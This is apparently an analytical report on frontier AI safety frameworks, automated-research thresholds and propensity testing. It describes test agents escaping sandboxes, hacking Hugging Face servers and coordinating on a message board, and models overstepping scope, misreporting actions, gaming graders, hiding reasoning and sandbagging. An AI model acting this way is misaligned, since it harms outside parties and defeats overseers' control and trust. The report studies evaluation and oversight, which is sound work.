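Testing more AI research ideas requires paying for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for chips, faster AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips was inconclusive. Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a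 developer would have to keep buying chips to benefit from them.

Progress may also stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient and leaves the other unchanged, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Progress would surge and then slow until AI could improve the second procedure as well.

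The acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. That would shorten the warning time more for cyberattacks than for biology, because a program can quickly test whether an exploit works, while testing a biological result requires someone to grow cells.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy or chips are unlikely to stall progress, because it has seen no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence about when a limit will come, since growth can look steady until shortly before a shortage begins.

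### Thresholds for a skill or an effect

Developers can define the dangerous level by what a model can do or by how the pace of progress changes. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses both. The table compares it with the levels in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Developer | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Skill |
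| Anthropic | The company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research | Effect, or a forecast of one |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect on researchers' work |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a better research scientist than any human | Skill |
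| OpenAI, Critical | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Skill |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Effect |

Either of OpenAI's two Critical conditions is enough on its own. Under Anthropic's second condition, the pace of progress must be double what the company would expect without significant AI help, and double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

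Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year. At double the pace, a year's gain would be 81-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the condition refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to the productivity of researchers. The difference is large. Cunningham and colleagues use the economists' rule that if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost indicates how much it contributes. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share applied to research as a whole, doubling every researcher's output would raise total research effort by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. Researchers would have to become eight times as productive to double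 total research effort.

Evaluators can test a model's AI research skills before its developer uses it for research, but they can confirm faster progress only after it has happened. For example, an index of AI capabilities might normally rise one point a month, with individual models scoring up to three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubled, a typical new model would be only three points above the old trend after three months, which could be chance. After six months the acceleration would be much clearer, but models would already have made a year's progress at the old pace.

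OpenAI recognises this difference by calling its skill condition a leading indicator and its speed condition a lagging one. Anthropic tries to avoid the delay by using the word "expect", which lets it act on a forecast. But outsiders can't check a forecast unless they know what the company predicted and why.

Skill thresholds are hard to use too. Anthropic once had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

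### What the indicators measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR reported in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the most that METR could measure without new tasks.

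A horizon of "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, so it gives little information about the current pace. The horizon would grow from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week in about nine months at the original rate, or in less than five months at twice that rate. Tests that can't measure beyond 16 hours would give the same result in both cases, at the time when policymakers most need to know which rate is correct.

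Other tests cover separate parts of research. In one benchmark, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Deciding what to study is harder than reproducing a result, and the evidence on models' research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude, in which Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. None of these tests measures how much AI speeds up a company's development of new models.

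Figures on code come from inside the companies, but they are also a poor guide to the speed of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck because people have trouble checking code as fast as Claude writes it. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's models did not improve eight times as fast, since more code is not necessarily better code and writing it is only part of research.

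Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of the company's research work. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate that work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

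### How much faster 26% could make research

A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, converts a share of work into a speed-up. Suppose people do a series of tasks one after another, and AI then does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast. The whole series runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 26% of the work took no time, all of it would be finished about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the speed would require AI to do half the work instantly. If AI were instead ten times as fast as people, it would have to do about 56% of the work to double the speed.

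This calculation holds only if *p* is a share of the time the work took before AI, the tasks run strictly in sequence, the remaining work takes as long as before, and nobody adds new tasks. The "leads 26% of the work" figure doesn't meet these conditions. A person still has to give the instruction and supervise, and if that took a third as long as doing the task by hand, the speed-up would be only 1.21. Slack messages are also a rough guide to how long a task would once have taken. The work doesn't run in sequence either, since about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

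The true speed-up could also be larger than the formula implies, because AI saves time at AL3 as well. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. If the 26% at AL4 took no time, the 64% took half as long as before and the other 10% stayed the same, research would run about 2.4 times as fast. The same index value could therefore accompany a small speed-up or more than a doubling. The index is good evidence that AI's role is growing quickly, but even an exact figure for the speed of research work would not show how much faster the models improve, because experiments still need computing power.

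### From "imminently" to "met"

Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling by September 2026. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 2 November, in a prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) three days later, after seeing private data and a private version of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between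 March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

The interval is wide enough to include speeds well below and well above a doubling. At the central estimate, if AI caused just over half of the increase, it alone would have raised the pace to a little more than 1.5 times its old level. That is compatible with Anthropic's wording, under which the doubling need only be "substantially attributable" to automation. Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz says that people who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, and that including more of Anthropic's internal models raised an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

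On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Evaluating one model therefore could not have settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

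These findings don't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because the speed of progress can double even if the loop is too weak to sustain further acceleration by itself. But their 9% estimate came before METR's review and relied on public data. The November evidence makes it less safe to assume that the loop is still weak.

Anthropic was right to act on an expectation, since waiting for proof would have used up some of the time the warning was meant to provide. It should also publish the forecast behind the decision, including the scores it expects from future models and when it expects them. If the models then fell well short of the forecast, outsiders would know the alarm had been premature.

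### Who can check the pace

The developers trying to reach this capability also hold nearly all the data on it. Evidence of rapid progress attracts investors, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic expected its shares to begin trading on 19 November, nine days after it announced that it had met the threshold. But crossing a threshold also brings costly safety measures and political attention, which gives a company reason to delay the announcement. An outsider can't tell from the announcement alone which incentive was stronger.

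METR's review was considerably better than a company's own account. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR got scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and was free to reach its own conclusions. However, Anthropic could remove private information from the published review, and McCandlish acknowledges that it removed a lot. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

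McCandlish argues that a full account would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a good reason to keep particular research methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall figures. Cunningham and colleagues list several figures that they think companies could share, including the growth in algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is split between staff and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be rough but would help show whether a shortage of chips is likely to slow the loop.

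Regular access would help more than a single review. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to its own staff's. Governments could also require the figures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. For automated research, those bodies would need data on unreleased models every few months, because checking only at public release could be a model generation too late.

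## Propensities and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. A capability test can show that agents are able to do this, but not that they will. Two months later, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it tended to behave in tests.

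### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that were stuck got out of their isolated environment to look for answers. They also set up a message board to share discoveries, and 93% of the exercises they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

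The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Many of the agents already had the hidden answer by then, but they carried on because they had read a public description of the grading and thought they also needed to show that they had used the right method. OpenAI's own grader didn't check the method, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

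Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and published its first account the next day, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). The unreleased model, a research prototype, drove most of the attack, while agents running on Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI rated no model Critical for cybersecurity until September, so Sol's rating was at most High. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told his staff to remember the attack as "the first true AI safety incident".

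On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The earliest warning signs came before that week, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

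Those signs concerned behaviour. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. When OpenAI later reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had tried to probe systems outside its assigned task more often as training went on. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of the signs. Evidence of a dangerous propensity existed about six weeks before the attack, but no one stopped the tests in response.

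A capability score could not have predicted which agents would join in. Some read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Another recognised that its task did not cover attacks on Hugging Face's real systems and paused, but it resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and was less inclined to slack off. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling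 users what it had done. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it misreported its own actions more than GPT-6 Astra did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. Users want a model that keeps working when a task gets hard, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent too. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating, its highest, so it cannot have withheld GPT-6.1 because of a higher capability rating.

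It is less clear what standard the model failed. Rai, Mint and Digital Trends give no pass mark in their accounts of Jain's interview, and they mention no published document that sets one. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties its release rules to capability levels, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised it at the time as underspecified, especially on models that act against their developer's wishes. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have had internal numerical limits, but it does not appear to have published the one that GPT-6.1 failed.

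OpenAI probably allowed some overstepping, because it released GPT-6 Astra, which also overstepped in some of the company's tests. OpenAI may have required a new model to behave at least as well as the previous one, which would fit the comparisons in the press accounts. Such a rule is easy to apply, but its strictness depends on how well the previous model behaved. If OpenAI had compared the new model with Sol, a much less restrained model could have passed.

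OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and the loss to users was modest because GPT-6 Astra remained available. But if a company keeps its limit private, it can relax the limit for the next model without outsiders noticing.

### What the British institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* says that during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

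The most serious case involved a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. According to the technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The rate was 8.2% (10 of 122 runs), with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, under AISI's unusual conditions. OpenAI says the instructions identified which simulated networks agents could attack and named several off-limits systems. But the legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, disabled some safeguards and did not explicitly tell them what they must not do online. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber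 testing* reports that configuration errors led some agents to believe, wrongly, that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, though it had never instructed the agents to deceive anyone.

In September, AISI published results from a safer test, in which every target was simulated. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Mint, these included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

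OpenAI's own tests rank Sol and Astra in the opposite order. The table gives the failure rates, all from tests without the released product's full safeguards.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted shortcut instead of solving a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
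| Looking for a way round an access barrier in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

AISI's finding and OpenAI's can both be correct. A model can complete an attack only if it has the skill, so AISI's result may reflect capability as well as propensity. Suppose, hypothetically, that both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 90%. Sol would complete the attack in 6% of runs and Astra in 27%, although they were equally inclined to attack. Evaluators therefore need to count attempts and completed attacks separately.

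Astra's behaviour may also depend on the kind of misconduct a task makes possible. OpenAI developed the shortcut test after the Hugging Face attack and says it did not train Astra on similar traps, although its training penalises cheating in other tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid shortcuts inside a test system without learning to leave outside software alone. OpenAI says the zero result provides limited evidence about other tasks.

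### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

A developer that wants to release a model has to show that bad behaviour is rare, which takes a great many tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's calculation for missing capabilities also applies here. If evaluators run *n* independent tests and see no bad behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of bad acts is about 0.1%. If customers then use the model 10 million times, the tests can't rule out 10,000 bad acts, though the true number could be zero. Evaluators would need about 3 million clean tests to lower the bound to ten bad acts in 10 million uses. If one bad act occurred during testing, they would need about 4,700 tests in total, instead of 3,000, to establish the same 0.1% bound.

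OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its staff's work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Even if it had received none, the result would still have been consistent with about 560 bad acts in 10 million similar uses.

How alarming 10,000 bad acts would be depends on what they are. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra sometimes gave an automated program broader permissions than a task required, which may do no damage. If one bad act in 1,000 caused serious harm, 10,000 would lead to ten serious incidents. A more capable model could do more damage with the same number of acts, so a developer has to consider capability when choosing a tolerable rate of bad acts.

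The calculation also assumes that one agent's behaviour does not affect another's, which was not true at Hugging Face. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one starts is about 63%. Usually one or two attack when the agents work separately, but if they share messages, the first attacker may recruit many of the others. Tests of single agents would miss this danger.

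### How the situation changes the rate

A model's rate of misbehaviour varies with the setting in which it runs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A developer can therefore make a model look much safer or more dangerous by choosing the test setting.

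The overall rate of rule-breaking also depends on the mix of tasks. It is the average of the rates for each kind of task, weighted by how often each kind comes up. Suppose one use in 1,000 involves an impossible task that the model can get around by breaking the rules, it does so half the time, and it never breaks them otherwise. The overall rate is then 0.05%, or 5,000 violations in 10 million uses. A test made up only of these impossible tasks would give a rate of 50%, while a small test of ordinary work would probably give zero.

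For this reason, AISI's 8.2% and OpenAI's 55.4% are evidence of what can go wrong under pressure, but they don't predict how often customers will see it. To predict that, a developer would also need to know how often customers set impossible tasks and what access they give the model for those tasks. The developer can learn this from usage records, but has to guess for a new product.

### When a model recognises the test

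Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

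OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its results. In a revision of 9 September, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card also reports on metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how people or programs will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when the model acts on that reasoning and so undermines the meaning of the test.

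OpenAI measures metagaming only when the model writes it in its chain of thought. But its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A fall in written metagaming could therefore mean that the model thinks about tests less, or only that it writes about them less. Transformer quotes one member of OpenAI's monitoring staff as "very worried" that Astra deliberately does badly on safety work it dislikes.

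Clean test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper bound on its rate of bad acts then rises from 0.1% to about 1%, or about 100,000 bad acts in 10 million uses. Evaluators would not know which 300 tests to count, so they could not calculate even this weaker bound with confidence.

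Awareness of being tested may also make a model behave worse, because it may attack a target it believes is fake. AISI is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. Recognising a test also does not guarantee restraint, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and kept going partly because of their reasoning about how it was graded.

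A bad result is still a useful warning, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real harm. A good result deserves much less trust unless evaluators can show that the model could not have recognised the test. Tasks taken from real work, like those in OpenAI's coding simulation, are harder to recognise than invented traps, but they rarely include the extreme situations in which models have behaved worst.

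### Capability, propensity or both

These difficulties support the usual practice of basing alarms on capability. A model's propensities remain uncertain even after thousands of tests find no bad behaviour. A developer that relies on good behaviour also has to be sure that nobody will change the model's instructions or steal it. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* asks the more basic question of how OpenAI defines "aligned" when it calls Astra the most aligned model available.

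The opposing argument is that dangerous capabilities are becoming too common to guide decisions. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its agents' hacking skills soon. If every leading model is above the capability threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and decisions must depend on how the models behave. OpenAI already calls alignment its "primary lever" for preventing a model from acting against people's wishes, with monitoring as an additional layer.

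CSIS argues for measuring both capabilities and propensities. It describes the Hugging Face attack as a case that combined dangerous capability with misalignment, and recommends repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs because tests before release cannot anticipate every situation. Google DeepMind's levels for instrumental reasoning, added to its framework in 2025, offer one way to connect the two, because they measure an ability that determines how far evaluators can trust a model's good behaviour. A model reaches these levels when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control without further safeguards.

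Combining capability and propensity evidence is the most convincing approach, provided that the two have different roles. Capability should determine how much protection a model needs, because a developer cannot assume that a capable model will behave safely. Propensity tests should be able to block a release, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra, but a clean result alone should not justify removing safeguards.

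A usable propensity threshold would have to specify the forbidden behaviour, the situations in which evaluators look for it, the highest acceptable rate and the number of tests. For instance, a developer could promise to withhold a model unless outside evaluators gave it 3,000 impossible tasks, both with and without the product's normal safeguards, and saw no attack on an outside system in either set. That result would establish only that the model attacks outside systems in at most 0.1% of tasks of that kind, and only if it did not recognise the tests. But the developer would have published its standard before it knew the result.

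## Anthropic's scaling policy and the duties a threshold creates

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework in which capability thresholds created duties for a model's developer. Under this Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reached a threshold needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had to stop training or releasing such models until the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, and by July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times.

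### Three generations of the policy

| Versions | Main thresholds | Interval | Safeguards owed | Duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Substantial help with catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Tests every three months, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute | A detailed list of ASL-3 controls | Yes, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction, and automated AI research | Tests after six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | ASL-3 protections, defined by what they must achieve; higher levels left largely undefined | Yes, unless a rival was passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
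| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | Known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | A Risk Report every three to six months | ASL-3 protections against weapons; monitoring, research goals and reports for the other risks | Only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

The first version of the policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the alarm and the dangerous level, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could therefore use four times as much effective compute by the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

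After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept these rules and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, omitted basic elicitation techniques from some tests, and failed to design the tests in one domain around the sixfold buffer. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing, and dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could yet predict the right size. Both reasons are sensible, but the longer interval reduces lead time. A capability that doubles every four months grows about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six.

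Version 2 was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and an unclear result counted against the model. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that it needed them.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed what those safeguards had to withstand. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, where the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon-makers were more likely to get unrestricted access by bypassing the model's refusals than by stealing the model. That is a reasonable reading of the threat model, but Anthropic changed the requirement just before having to meet it.

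### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3 replaced that commitment with two lists. The first contains the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

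The difference is greatest in security. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that protection of model weights against state-level thieves (Security Level 4 on RAND's scale) is now only an industry recommendation. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Each Risk Report explains how a model's capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards relate to one another, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports also cover some models used only inside Anthropic, where a dangerous model could do harm before any public release.

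Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires the company to delay in two situations, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor close to having one can make a strong case for its safety. Neither duty applies in the most likely situation, where several companies are close and the quality of their safeguards is poor or unknown. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

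### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It says this mostly failed because thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, neither quick tests nor slow laboratory trials could settle how high the risk was. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models despite this uncertainty, but it had little evidence to persuade others to act.

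Anthropic also says it might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels by itself. It cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable intelligence services, is "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it met that standard might have to pause indefinitely.

The most disputed argument is Anthropic's view that the world could become more dangerous if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies carried on. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful company's models add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's add 4%. If the careful company pauses, the total falls from 5% to 4%. The pause increases the total risk only if the rival then attracts so many customers and researchers, or drops so many precautions, that its risk rises above 5%. That could happen, but Anthropic has published no such estimate. The argument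 also assumes that the company making it is the careful one, which each of its competitors can assume about itself.

According to Williams and Freund, another reason is that burdensome duties gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They also report that Karnofsky, the best-known advocate of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.

### Whether the promise was about to bind

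The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among criticisms of Anthropic, saying that it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the list and the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, including strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they do not rebut the complaint that Anthropic removed a rule when following it was about to become expensive.

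The timing gives that complaint some support. Version 3 removed the threshold for entry-level AI research two weeks after Anthropic said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. But crossing it would not have stopped development if Anthropic could show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, so removing the threshold lifted only a modest immediate burden.

In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Meeting the equivalent threshold under version 2.2 would have required much more, including at least the ASL-4 security standard, which Williams and Freund equate with Security Level 4. Unless its security was already that good, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the clause on rivals. Anthropic dropped the promise less than nine months before it would probably have been tested.

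But the earlier promise was less firm than many people believed. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it whenever another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which is a far more ordinary event. Even before version 3, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They were critical of version 3 at first but came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep.

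An empty promise is worse than none because it misleads governments about how much protection they have. But Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for a fixed period or, as Williams and Freund suggest, promised minimum staff or spending for its safety goals. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames collective inaction should campaign harder for regulation. In October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic promised a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

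### The duties that followed in November

Anthropic has met the automated-research threshold, so its own plans require it to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for threats, and systematically assess its models' behaviour. Its staff must become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such workarounds. Anthropic must also report on this work and submit the reports to outside review.

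Anthropic had finished or started some of this work before the threshold was met. It launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, nearly three months early, it reached its goal of outperforming bug bounties, with an automated system for attacking its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Alerts are meant to prompt early preparation, but because some of the work had already begun, the announcement changed less than its wording might suggest. As Zinner notes, Anthropic said in its filing only that it was "evaluating the implications".

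Anthropic took a more substantial step soon after its shares began trading. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Amodei postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and raise its standards for the model's behaviour before training began. Amodei called the delay precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The old policy might have required a similar delay in this situation, but under version 3.4 Anthropic chose to delay and can also decide when its preparations are good enough.

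### OpenAI's framework and its unfinished revision

On paper, OpenAI has kept a firmer rule than Anthropic. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards.

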